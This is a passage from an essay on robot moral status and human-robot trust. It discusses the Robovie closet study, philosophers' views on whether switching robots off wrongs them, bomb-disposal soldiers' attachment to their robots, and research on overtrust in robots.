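| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
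| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| Robovie should get paid if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| Robovie should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

All the children thought it would be fine to put a broom in the closet, and 98% thought it would be wrong to put a person there. About half thought it would be wrong to put Robovie there. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not".

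A child who says that something is "not all right" might mean only that it is rude or against the rules, not that it is morally wrong. Kahn and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test. A child also had to say that putting Robovie in the closet would be wrong even in a country where people put robots in closets all the time, and had to give a moral reason, such as harm or unfairness to Robovie. Only 31% of the children passed. But when the researchers asked the same questions about a person in the closet, only 74% passed, so the test misses some real moral objections.

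The ownership figures also need care because they count only the children who clearly said that a person could not own or sell Robovie. The researchers grouped undecided and missing answers with the rest, so fewer than 86% of the children positively accepted ownership and fewer than 89% accepted a sale. Kahn and colleagues conclude that most children thought people could buy and sell Robovie.

That conclusion is less secure because the children answered differently when the question changed. When asked to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth that had no people, only robots like Robovie, 63% said it would not be all right for the aliens to sell the robots, and 79% said it would not be all right to crush them for recycling. The researchers wanted to find out whether robots mattered to the children when no human interests were at stake, but they also changed the wording. A child who knows that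 shops sell robots could answer yes to "Can a person sell Robovie?" as a matter of fact, whereas the alien question asked whether selling was all right.

The researchers were partly responsible for the children's belief in Robovie's abilities. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% disagreed, although the other child was right. As with the iCat, everyone heard the robot protest, so the experiment can't show how much the protest influenced their answers. Robovie itself raised one of the children's arguments, fairness, which made up 35% of their reasons for keeping it out of the closet, compared with 10% of their reasons for keeping a person out.

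Kahn and colleagues think it unlikely that the children were only playing along, as they would with a puppet, because they kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them. They also cite an experiment in which Severson asked younger children directly whether they were pretending. The children said they were when they attributed feelings to a stuffed dog, but not when they attributed them to Pleo, a robot dinosaur. Over-attribution of mind is therefore a better explanation than pretence.

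Hardly any of the children protested at the time. While a second experimenter was taking Robovie away, 58% looked at the first, whom they already knew, but the researchers recorded a spoken response from no more than 4%. Children may keep quiet in front of an adult who seems to be in charge, so their silence doesn't show that they approved.

More of the children objected to Robovie's interrupted turn than to the closet. This difference matters for switching robots off, although nobody switched Robovie off or asked the children about doing so. Robovie's complaint about the dark only makes sense if it stays on. If the experimenter had switched it off first, it could not have been lonely in the closet, even on the most generous view of its mind, but it would still have missed its turn.

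### Bryson: build robots that owners owe nothing

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson's position implies that the experimenter did Robovie no wrong, and that any fault lies with whoever wrote its lines. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that people should treat robots as servants they own, though she does not mean that robots are people whom it is acceptable to own. She argues that people choose everything about a robot, including its goals, so a robot cannot find frustration distressing unless somebody programs it to, and she sees no reason to do that. In her view, someone can abuse a robot only in the way they can abuse a piano, by damaging it wastefully.

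Bryson thinks the obligations fall on builders, who must make robots to which owners owe nothing. Builders should continuously back up a robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building. They should avoid making robots look human if possible. They should also give owners access to the program behind the social behaviour, which would help owners think of the robot as a machine. Robovie looks roughly human and says it has feelings, so Bryson's remedy for the closet scene would be to change the robot.

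On this view, an owner needs no excuse to switch a robot off. Bryson remarks that an owner who wants to go to bed early can turn the robot off without asking its opinion, but she mentions this as a danger to the owner. People have limited time for relationships, and a robot that never minds being ignored is easier company than a person, so they may come to prefer the robot.

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, objects that ownership doesn't settle what a robot is owed. People once owned other people, and they still own animals, which most of us think we can wrong. If a robot turned out to have moral status, that would be a reason to question whether anyone should own it. Bryson can accept all this because her argument rests on what builders put into a robot, and she agrees that it would be wrong to build one that was owed the same treatment as a person.

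Bryson has a harder time answering the practical worry that builders won't comply with her rule. Danaher expects the wish to make lifelike robots to overwhelm any rule against it, and he adds that a robot with no sign of intention or desire would hardly be a robot. Bryson's rule is looser than this suggests, since she doesn't object to people naming or petting their robots. She points out that some people talk to their plants and have neighbours who know that plants don't understand. She wants most people to know that robots are machines. The children in Seattle show that this knowledge is easily undermined when a robot says otherwise. An adult in the room told them that Robovie was just a robot, and 60% still thought it had feelings. This is a reason to take her design rule more seriously, but it also suggests that telling people the facts, which she relies on, may not be enough.

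### Darling: what cruelty does to people

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, accepts that today's robots feel nothing but still sees a case for protecting some of them. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she considers limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to animal abuse laws.

Part of Darling's case comes from Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to be useful breaks no duty to the dog, since people have duties only to rational beings. But he also thought that the man damages his own humanity, and that someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Darling extends this to robots that people treat as companions. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery reduces the argument to two premises: people who regularly mistreat robots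 that seem sentient become more likely to mistreat humans, and people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat humans. If both are true, people ought not to mistreat such robots, even though the robots have no claim to good treatment.

Darling also appeals to attachment. According to a passage from her paper in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), society may want to protect animals because people are attached to them, regardless of the animals' capacities. People can become attached to robots too. On this argument, a law against smashing companion robots would protect the feelings of the people who care about them.

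In the closet case, Darling's approach focuses on the child and the experimenter. The child watches an adult dismiss Robovie's plea with "You're just a robot" and give no better reason than that nobody needs Robovie any more. If the child believes Robovie has feelings, this is a bad lesson in how to treat someone who is frightened. The adult could have avoided most of the harm by letting Robovie make its last guess and thanking it for the game, and there would then have been nothing wrong with putting it in the closet.

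Switching off a robot isn't ordinarily cruel, so it doesn't accustom anyone to cruelty. A robot that begs every night to be left on is a harder case. Its owner must either give in and lose control of the machine, or get used to ignoring what sounds like fear, which is the hardening that worried Kant. The sensible solution is to design the robot not to beg. Flattery reaches a related conclusion, that people who accept the Kantian argument have some reason not to produce the robots it would protect. In practice, this brings Darling's argument close to Bryson's.

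### Does cruelty to robots spread to people?

The Kantian argument depends on a psychological claim that researchers could test. The claim is that robots set off the reactions that normally restrain people from cruelty, that repeatedly overriding these reactions weakens them, and that the weakening carries over to how people treat humans.

There is reasonable evidence for the first step. Flattery cites a 2009 study in which people who watched videos of robots being mistreated felt more empathy for humanlike robots than for ones that looked like machines. In 2015, a video of a Boston Dynamics employee kicking Spot, the company's robot dog, upset many people, although no one supposed that Spot could suffer. Darling has run workshops in which groups played with Pleo dinosaurs for about 45 minutes, and everyone refused when told to destroy them. These workshops were not controlled experiments,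 and people may have refused for other reasons, such as not wanting to break an expensive toy in front of others.

The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that someone who kicks a dog does so believing that it feels pain, whereas someone who kicks a robot believes that it feels nothing. She therefore sees no reason to expect a habit of kicking robots to affect how a person treats beings that can suffer. Flattery replies that moral reactions don't depend much on such beliefs, as the response to the Spot video shows. This is a good reply about immediate reactions, but a person can have the same immediate reaction to two things and still learn to act differently towards them. Medical students get used to cutting into bodies, and we don't expect this to make them violent.

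In 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, the last step of the argument and the one on which it most depends. The nearest comparison is with violent video games. After decades of research, some studies link these games to increased aggression and others find no link, but none has conclusively shown that they cause real-world violence. Kahn and colleagues cite the research on violent games and television as a reason to worry about robots. Hitting a robot could have a stronger effect than playing a violent game because the robot is physically present and reacts to the blow, or a weaker one because few people would spend as many hours doing it.

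As of 2026, the claim that cruelty to robots spreads to people rests on comparisons with animals and games, unless a newer experiment has tested it. Such an experiment would have to randomly assign people to treat a robot harshly or kindly for some weeks and then observe how they treated other people, rather than only give them a questionnaire about their feelings towards the robot.

One version of the argument rests on character and does not need the claim. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) reports that a woman once told Darling she would have no problem torturing a robot, and asked whether this made her a bad person. Darling said yes. Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center suggested that this is virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. If somebody enjoys making a robot scream, we may think badly of them even if they never hurt a person. But this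 is a weaker basis for a law because, according to the discussion in Zuckerman's notes, the law generally forbids acts for their consequences. It also gives no reason to leave a robot on, since turning a machine off at bedtime does not show bad character.

### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel: relations before properties

Bryson and Darling both start by assuming that robots like Robovie have no inner life. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think it is a mistake to start with inner properties. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh argues that people know a robot only as it appears to them, not as it is in itself, and that how it appears depends on the social setting. He says the usual moral theories also have a social setting, since they developed in modern societies that emphasise individuals and their preferences. He thinks these theories can't be separated from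 that history, but he doesn't conclude that they are wrong.

In joint work that Danaher summarises, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel add that philosophers can't agree which properties matter or find out for certain who has them. They also object that choosing the properties has historically been a way to leave people out, including women and slaves. They turn instead to Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the basic fact of our existence is that others intrude on us and demand a response. Some of these others "take on a face", meaning we come to see them as members of the moral community. They note that animals tend to take on a face when people name them and share a home with them. Gunkel has since extended this analysis to robots.

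By the time the second experimenter came in, Robovie had a name and had just hugged the child. It may well have taken on a face for the child, while the experimenter saw equipment to put away. The relational approach explains how the two could see the same event so differently. But the experiment can't show that the relationship mattered to the children apart from their beliefs about Robovie's mind. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their answers, 57 tended to rate Robovie highly both as a social partner and as a being with mental states, and the other 33 gave it moderate to low ratings on both.

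Coeckelbergh and Gunkel give no rule about switching a robot off, and Danaher notes that they never meant their approach to give clear guidance of that kind. Their approach seems to permit switching robots off in most homes. A family that says goodnight to its robot and switches it off has made this part of the relationship, and the same robot is there in the morning. Telling a robot "We aren't in need of you anymore" is different because it ends the relationship, whether or not anyone switches the robot off.

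This view seems to make moral standing depend on being noticed. Danaher asks whether it would matter that a robot had no name, or no embodied relations with people, if it behaved just as a human does. Among humans, a friendless stranger needs moral protection at least as much as a popular neighbour does. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can reply that lists of properties have failed the same people, because those who drew up the lists could exclude anyone they liked. This is true, but relationships have been no more reliable, since slave owners lived in the same houses as the people they enslaved and knew their names. Danaher thinks the lesson may be that people were wrong to ignore how much those they excluded behaved like them.

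### Jecker: the value of the relationship

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, also begins with relationships, but her answer is more definite. In *Can we wrong a robot?*, she bases moral standing on the value found in relationships. The University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says* quotes her answering yes to the paper's title question. She accepts that robots may lack consciousness, but people can highly value their relationships with them, and this may itself justify respecting the robots for what they contribute to those relationships.

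Jecker argues that Western societies find this strange partly because of their traditions. She points to Shinto, the Japanese belief that spirits inhabit all things, and to the Sherpas' reverence for the Himalayas. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atiure and Ajei, 2022) makes a related argument based on ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands persons through their relations with others.

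The child in Seattle had known Robovie for only 15 minutes, so on Jecker's view their relationship gives the child only a slight reason to object to the closet. Her view applies better to her own example of care homes, where robots lead exercises, read stories and play games with residents. Suppose a resident has spent every morning for two years with such a robot. Staff who shove it into a cupboard in front of her and say that nobody needs it show no regard for something valuable. Powering it down overnight does no such harm and may be necessary to keep it working. Erasing its memory of those two years without good reason would be much more serious.

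It is less clear that the staff would wrong the robot. Someone who carelessly loses a neighbour's wedding ring does something bad because of what the ring means in a marriage, but they wrong the neighbour, not the ring. Jecker's comparison with nature is a partial answer. People value a mountain or a night sky for its own sake, not only because it is useful or reminds them of someone, so a thing without a mind can deserve more than a tool does. But valuing a thing for its own sake does not by itself show that it can be wronged.

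If the staff may wipe the robot after the resident dies so that it can learn about somebody else, their earlier duty was probably to her. If wiping it would wrong the robot, then the robot has a claim of its own, but the relationship that was supposed to explain this claim is over. Most people would probably wipe it, perhaps after saving some recordings for the family. Jecker's argument gives good reasons to be careful with a robot that somebody loves, but that person's interests can explain nearly all of them.

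### Danaher: when switching off needs a justification

Unlike these views, Danaher's ethical behaviourism gives a robot a claim against an ordinary power-down, if the robot behaves enough like an animal or a person. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should give it the same status. For a robot equivalent to an animal, he writes, people may have a duty not to damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without an overriding moral justification.

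His reason is that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has. Many people think that a dog matters morally because it can feel pain. Danaher can agree, but he points out that nobody observes the dog's pain. People see it recoil and hear it yelp, and infer that it is in pain. He argues that the same behaviour, shown just as consistently, is enough for a robot to matter morally too. Anyone who disagrees must either name something observable that the robot lacks or reconsider how they judge dogs. He counts brain activity as behaviour because instruments can record it.

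Robovie doesn't meet this standard. Danaher gives the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and is out running and jumping the next day. The later behaviour is good evidence that the friend was faking. Similarly, someone who tested Robovie for a week without the operator would presumably find that it didn't avoid dark rooms, seek company or show other signs of fear. Putting it in the closet would therefore be permissible. If a future robot behaved like a frightened animal in every test, people would need a serious reason, such as overheating, to shut it away or switch it off, and having no more use for it would not be enough.

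Danaher says that the standard for moral status might be low, perhaps behaving like a chicken or a mouse, and that robots might soon meet it if they haven't already. He does not say that any present robot has moral status.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that Danaher leaves out relevant evidence. When a dog shrinks from a blow, we infer that it feels pain because pain best explains its behaviour. Resemblance alone can't settle whether a robot has moral status. Smids imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. It resembles no animal, but if a robot dog with the same processing capacities has moral status, this robot does too. What matters must be some property that both robots have, such as sentience, and their behaviour is only evidence of it. But if we want the best explanation of that behaviour,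 we should also consider how the robot was made and what its designers intended. In Robovie's case, the best explanation of its apparent fear of the dark is that psychologists wanted to see how children would react to it.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller raises a similar objection, that a robot's programming already explains its behaviour. Danaher replies that being designed does not rule out moral status. Parents may one day choose their children's genes, and those children would matter as much as any others. If you found out after twenty years of marriage that your spouse was a silicon-based alien, you would not conclude that they no longer mattered.

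These examples show that an unusual origin doesn't rule out feelings, but not that we should ignore what we know about a particular origin. If a robot says "I'm scared" because a script triggers the line at a set moment, the script explains the words completely, whereas nothing comparable explains away the alien's twenty years of affection. Danaher interprets behaviour so broadly that he might accept the script as observable evidence too. But then people would have to look inside the robot before deciding, and his theory would differ much less from Smids's. This matters more now that language models can produce fearful talk consistently and without a script, because their training on human writing is a plausible explanation for that talk.

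Danaher also argues that people who are unsure whether a being matters morally should treat it as if it does, because it is worse to mistreat something that matters than to be considerate to something that doesn't. Bryson and Smids both stress that being considerate to robots that don't matter can do harm, because people might spend time and money on them that other people need. Smids adds that someone might risk their life to save a robot.

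Caution before erasing a robot is reasonable even if the chance that the robot matters is small, because keeping a backup usually takes few resources. Refusing to power a robot down, however, can be dangerous, and a mistaken power-down can at least be reversed. Danaher allows that robots with moral status might not need exactly the same protections as the beings they resemble. But reversibility doesn't make a power-down harmless if the robot has the status of a person. A doctor who anaesthetised a healthy patient overnight for being tiresome would wrong them, even if they woke up well.

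Danaher also has a reason to care how designers prepare a robot to be switched off. He borrows the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that people who decide to have a child should try to have the one with the best possible life. Danaher finds this more convincing for robots than for children, because makers have more control over a robot and no one has to take medical risks to follow the principle. By his behavioural standard, a robot that showed terror every evening would have a worse life than one that finished its game and shut down calmly, so makers who could build either should build the calm one.

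## Robots as team members: bomb disposal and the lamp AUR

A bomb-disposal team can decide how to work with its robot without settling whether it owes the robot anything. For the team, respecting the robot's agency is part of working safely, because they send it to places where a person might die and need to know what that particular machine does well and how it tends to fail.

### Sgt. Talon, Elly and Fido

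In Iraq and Afghanistan, American explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) teams used PackBot and Talon robots, small vehicles with a camera and an arm, to inspect and disarm roadside bombs. According to Brookings' *Robots at war*, a team typically went on more than 600 calls during a tour in Iraq and dealt with about two devices a day. An operator drove the robot by radio with a controller much like a computer game controller. The robot could do a few things on its own, such as turning itself upright or retracing its path after losing radio contact.

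Soldiers nevertheless named these robots and credited them with character. Sandry's *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots* describes a robot called Sgt. Talon, which was known for its reliability because it kept working after bombs had exploded in front of it. The one time it broke down, the team lost the robot that went in its place. One soldier suggested that Sgt. Talon had shut down "because he knew something bad would happen".

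Soldiers who brought in a damaged robot often wanted that same robot back. Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* describes a soldier who arrived at the repair shop in tears with a robot called Scooby-Doo. The staff assured him he would get a new one, but he wanted only Scooby-Doo.

*The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), a dissertation based on interviews with 23 US military bomb disposal personnel, provides the fullest evidence. All of them defined a robot as a tool or machine. But one had named his Talon robot Elly, called it "honey" while taking bombs apart with it, and described the team's robots as almost part of the family. Another had a robot called Fido, which he kept clean and charged as if it were a dog. Another team slept in its truck with a Talon in the centre aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with.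 When a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team got another robot and voted on its name.

Many of the operators' feelings were less warm. An army sergeant told Carpenter that if his team felt anything towards their robots, it was mostly anger and frustration, because the robots lost radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason. Operators relied on the robots but distrusted them, and spoke of them as living things while insisting that they were tools. Carpenter calls this mixture the Robot Accommodation Dilemma.

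Carpenter did 23 interviews and recruited partly through social networks, so the study can't establish how common any of this was. But it does show that the same person can hold both views of a robot, sometimes within one answer. A navy team leader, called Jed in the dissertation, said a destroyed robot had given its life, then called it just a machine, and finally a "poor little fella".

### Why they wanted the same robot back

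Ian Roderick, whose work Sandry discusses, studied news reports and press releases from the US Department of Defense. He argues that people treat bomb disposal robots as agents because the robots' role is to save soldiers from injury and death, not because anyone mistakes them for autonomous machines. Sandry agrees that the role matters but thinks the soldiers' own words also show that they anthropomorphize the robot or tend to see it as an animal.

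Some of Carpenter's findings favour Sandry. Her interviewees used human language for robots but not for their other tools. A bomb suit also protects lives, so if a life-saving role were enough, some of them should have talked about the suit in the same way. Jed said that a robot was unlike a hammer or a wrench because it visibly moved, seemingly on its own. But he also said that affection grew because the robot had done work that could have killed him, which is Roderick's point. The two explanations are compatible, since movement makes the robot seem somewhat alive and the danger gives soldiers a reason to care about it.

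Some of the character that soldiers saw in a robot was also real, but belonged to the operator. A marine told Carpenter, half in jest, that you could recognise the person at the controls by how the robot worked. Others described the robot as an extension of their hands. When a colleague is driving, the robot's movements express the colleague's intentions, so an observer who sees caution or impatience in them may be right that it is there but wrong to attribute it to the robot.

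Operators also had a practical reason to want a robot repaired. Elly's operator explained that each robot had its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that losing one after four months would mean learning a new robot. Colin Angle, then chief executive of iRobot, which made the PackBot, called the soldiers' bond with their machines "very rational" in an NZ Herald report. According to Sandry, repair technicians, who had not spent months learning one machine's quirks, were more matter-of-fact about replacing robots that were beyond repair.

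### A lamp that learns the task

A radio-controlled robot has no view of its own about what should happen next, so Sandry turns to AUR, a robotic desk lamp that Guy Hoffman built at MIT. AUR had a jointed arm and could shine light in different colours. Its designers kept it looking like a lamp. MIT Media Lab's *An adaptive robotic lighting assistant for fluent teamwork* explains that they wanted to explore what relationship a person could have with an object through gesture and movement alone.

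Hoffman and Breazeal (2008), in *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, had people work with AUR on a repetitive task. Each of the workspace's three locations had a cardboard square with four small doors cut into it, and behind each door was the name of a colour. The person read from a sheet which location to go to and which door to open, then had to get AUR to shine the right colour there. They could say "come" or "go" to make the lamp point towards their hand, which it tracked through a glove, and then name a colour. A buzzer marked each success. People repeated a sequence of eight such steps ten times, as fast as they could.

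In the reactive mode, AUR waited for instructions and followed them. In the other mode, which Hoffman and Breazeal call fluency, it also learned the sequence and began to anticipate. It did this by adding an expectation to what its sensors detected. Let α be the signal from the sensors, σ the strength of the expectation, and θ the level at which the lamp acts. Then the lamp moves when

α + σ ≥ θ

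Suppose a hand can be anywhere from the far right (x = 1) to the far left (x = −1), and the signal for "left" is α = max(−x, 0). If the threshold θ is 0.6 and the lamp has no expectation, the hand has to reach x = −0.6 before the lamp turns left. If practice has given the lamp an expectation of 0.4, it turns when the hand reaches x = −0.2. AUR used the last three steps to estimate what would come next. A second mechanism linked the lamp's position to the colour people usually asked for there, so after some practice AUR could produce that colour without a command.

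Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 38 people, but a hardware failure on the last day left them with 33. Each person worked with the lamp in only one mode.

| Measure | Reactive (15 people) | Anticipating (18 people) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per sequence | 141 seconds | 116 seconds | Yes |
| Total task time | 1,402 seconds | 1,196 seconds | Yes |
| Sense of fluent teamwork (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.93 | Yes |
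| Robot's contribution to the team (1 to 7) | 2.85 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Robot adapted to the person (1 to 7) | 3.47 | 5.94 | Yes |
| Trust in the robot (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.42 | No |
| Person's own commitment (1 to 7) | 6.40 | 5.83 | No |

Anticipation cut the time per sequence by about 18%, and people spent about a fifth less of their time idle. The paper also reports a shorter delay before the lamp responded, but the spreads printed for that measure are far too wide for the reported significance, so there is probably a misprint.

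People who worked with the anticipating lamp also attributed more human characteristics to it, and only people in this group gave it a gender or called it intelligent. Several called it a teammate, whereas someone in the reactive group felt they were controlling the robot and not working in a team with it. One person felt relief when the lamp did what they were about to ask for.

Others in the anticipating group felt worse about themselves. They worried that their mistakes were slowing the lamp down, and one wrote, "I am obsolete". Nobody in the reactive group made such comments. Hoffman and Breazeal had not expected this, and suggest that people may need to feel more accomplished than the robot they work with. Sandry's argument doesn't consider this drawback of good teamwork. A person who thinks the lamp is better at the task may be reluctant to overrule it.

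### How tempered anthropomorphism works

Sandry recommends what she calls tempered anthropomorphism, which means reading a robot socially while staying aware that it is a different kind of thing. She thinks people can't avoid reading robots this way, since they make sense of an unfamiliar moving thing by comparing it with something they already know. Even AUR, which looked like a lamp, became a "good friend" to one participant and possibly an animal to another.

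The comparison is useful because it helps people learn from a robot's movements. When a bomb-disposal robot's camera swings towards a doorway, a nearby soldier sees it "look" at the doorway and can guess where it will go next. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "small behaviors" for the glances, gestures and shifts of position that people constantly make, intentionally or not. Sandry argues that people read a robot's movements in the same way, and that this lets them coordinate with it without waiting for a formal signal.

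People keep correcting this reading when they look at the machine. A Talon has no face, and someone who has just thought of it as looking at a doorway can see that it is a camera on a vehicle. They then remember that it can do things no person or dog can. It fits into narrow spaces and may carry a sensor that detects heat or chemicals, and because it is a machine, the team can send it towards a bomb. They also remember its limits. If the robot stops in the doorway, "it doesn't want to go in" is a reason to look more closely, but the operator should also consider a lost radio signal.

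Neither view permanently replaces the other. Sandry describes people as constantly reassessing the robot while they work with it, and growing more confident in its particular abilities over time. She draws on Levinas's view that another being always remains partly beyond our understanding, but uses only his account of communication, not his ethics. She compares the robot to a car, which people may name and talk to but still sell.

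The remark about Sgt. Talon's premonition is harmless as a joke or as a tribute to a reliable machine. But if the correction fails and a soldier really believes that the robot can sense danger, the soldier might call off a mission because of a flat battery or leave a real fault unrepaired.

The AUR experiment supports part of this account. People worked faster with a lamp that anticipated them, and they also saw it more socially. But the experiment can't show that seeing it socially made them faster, because the anticipating lamp moved sooner, which would save time even if its user saw it as only a lamp. The experiment also didn't test whether a machinelike form helps, since AUR looked the same in both modes. Hoffman and Breazeal would have needed a second robot with the same software and a face to find out whether the face made people forget they were working with a machine.

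AUR's double-take shows how a social reading of a robot can be useful and how it can go wrong. Sandry describes a participant who directs the lamp to the wrong place. The lamp turns towards the place it has learned to expect, then turns to "look" back at the person, who pauses and corrects the instruction. In her reading, the person respects the robot's point of view enough to reconsider. Hoffman and Breazeal, however, describe a double-take as happening when the lamp's expectation is wrong. The lamp starts to move, its sensor readings contradict the expectation, and it corrects itself.

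A double-take shows that the lamp's expectation and the person's instruction disagree, but not which is right, so the person should check the sheet. Sandry goes a little further when she says that the person accepts that the lamp "knows best". That is true in her example, but someone who always accepted it would also follow the lamp when it was wrong.

### Calibrated trust and overtrust

Trust in a robot is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability at the task warrants. Relying on it more is overtrust, and relying on it less is undertrust. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that designers aim to calibrate trust instead of maximising it. They can reduce overtrust by revealing the conditions under which the robot may fail, and undertrust by demonstrating what it can do.

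Bomb-disposal operators had plenty of opportunity to learn how far to trust their robots. One air force sergeant told Carpenter that he never had much confidence in his robot, because its batteries died and it swerved out of control and banged into walls. If the robot was as unreliable as he described, his low confidence was justified. A marine said that an operator who doesn't know a robot's limitations is in trouble, and that the remedy is training. These operators gave their robots names, but seeing the robots fail so often probably kept them from trusting the machines blindly.

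People in an unfamiliar building with an alarm going off are in a much worse position. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports what happened when a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. The robot first led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. It did this badly for half of the 26 people in the main experiment. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it going into the wrong room and circling twice before finding the right one.

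The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

The researchers tested more serious failures on another 16 people. In some cases, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants across all the trials followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it, and only three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the five who didn't must have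 been in these later trials, where 11 of 16 still followed it.

The result surprised the researchers, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously. Most participants were students who knew they were in a study, so some may have guessed that the fire wasn't real. A robot with "Emergency Guide" on its side also looks like something the building's managers have installed and checked, so visitors could reasonably assume that it could lead them to a back exit. Following it there is therefore a milder mistake than following it to a blocked room. A comparison group that met the smoke without a robot would show how many people would have gone back the way they came.

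The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. If the pressure explains the difference, people may give a robot's past mistakes the least weight in emergencies, when remembering them matters most.

This complicates Sandry's argument, because the guide robot was plainly a machine. Its appearance would have reminded anyone that it was not a person, but people often assume that machines don't make mistakes. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said that people seemed to believe such robots know more about the world than they do. Tempering therefore has to include awareness of the mistakes a particular robot makes, which a machinelike body doesn't provide. Wagner and Robinette began by asking whether people would trust a rescue robot enough.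 Penn State's *CAREER*, a later project, set out to develop evacuation robots that actively prevent overtrust.

### Newer evidence on trust

A friendly manner can make the problem worse. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students each searched an outdoor area with a robotic dog, taking turns with it to find cubes that helped decode a message. The dog found useful cubes for half of the students and mostly failed for the rest. The researchers also varied its attentiveness. The attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and lowered its head when the student didn't. The inattentive dog kept its distance and showed no response. In both conditions, an operator controlled the dog from inside a nearby building.

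Each student then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog stood next to the answer it recommended before the student chose. The dog was wrong on five. Students whose dog had been bad at searching but attentive followed its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had been good at searching. Students with a bad and inattentive dog followed it less. The difference between the two groups with a bad dog was borderline on the puzzles (p = .05) but much clearer on a trust questionnaire (p < .001). In interviews, 68% of those with the bad but attentive dog reported high trust, compared with 30% of those with the bad and inattentive one. One student said that the dog wasn't always right but "made me feel that I could count on it".

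Manor and colleagues suggest applying this in warehouses, where an attentive robot arm could keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. That may help while a robot is learning and its errors do little harm. When errors matter, though, the worker needs to notice them, and a cheerful gesture that hides unreliability is a design fault. AUR's double-take is a better model than the dog's happy dance because it makes a person look again at the task, while the dance doesn't show whether the dog can solve a puzzle.

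Explanations don't necessarily help either. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembers 5 p.m. Imagining themselves as the user, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten gave other answers.

Some participants saw a robot that gave a detailed explanation, including records of how the schedule had been changed from a family account. About 35% of them suspected that someone else had altered the robot's information, compared with 5% of those who heard no explanation. But neither the explanation nor a more sociable manner significantly affected which time participants chose. Many followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference.

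Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust. The term is too strong for some participants, because a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory and nobody told them which time was correct. It fits those who thought the robot was probably wrong and still took its advice. However, none of them had to take a pill, and in real life they could have phoned a pharmacist.

Research on chatbots suggests that people need feedback to judge how much to rely on a machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right. Chatbots have no bodies, but the finding fits the robot studies. Bomb-disposal operators saw at once when a robot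 drove into a wall, while Manor's students never learned whether the dog's puzzle answers were correct.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* argues that the most worrying user is someone who has taken things from a robot's hand many times without trouble, because their confidence keeps growing while the hardware wears out. It recommends structured first sessions in which new owners experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. The EOD operators' remarks suggest that these sessions would need repeating, since a robot's quirks change as it ages.

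### Has anyone risked a person to save a robot?

The best-known story comes from Peter Singer, a defence analyst who wrote a book about robots in war. According to Live Science, he described a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that had been knocked out. If the story is accurate, the soldier risked his life for a robot, but attachment is only one possible motive. The account is second-hand, and the article doesn't give the soldier's name or his reasons.

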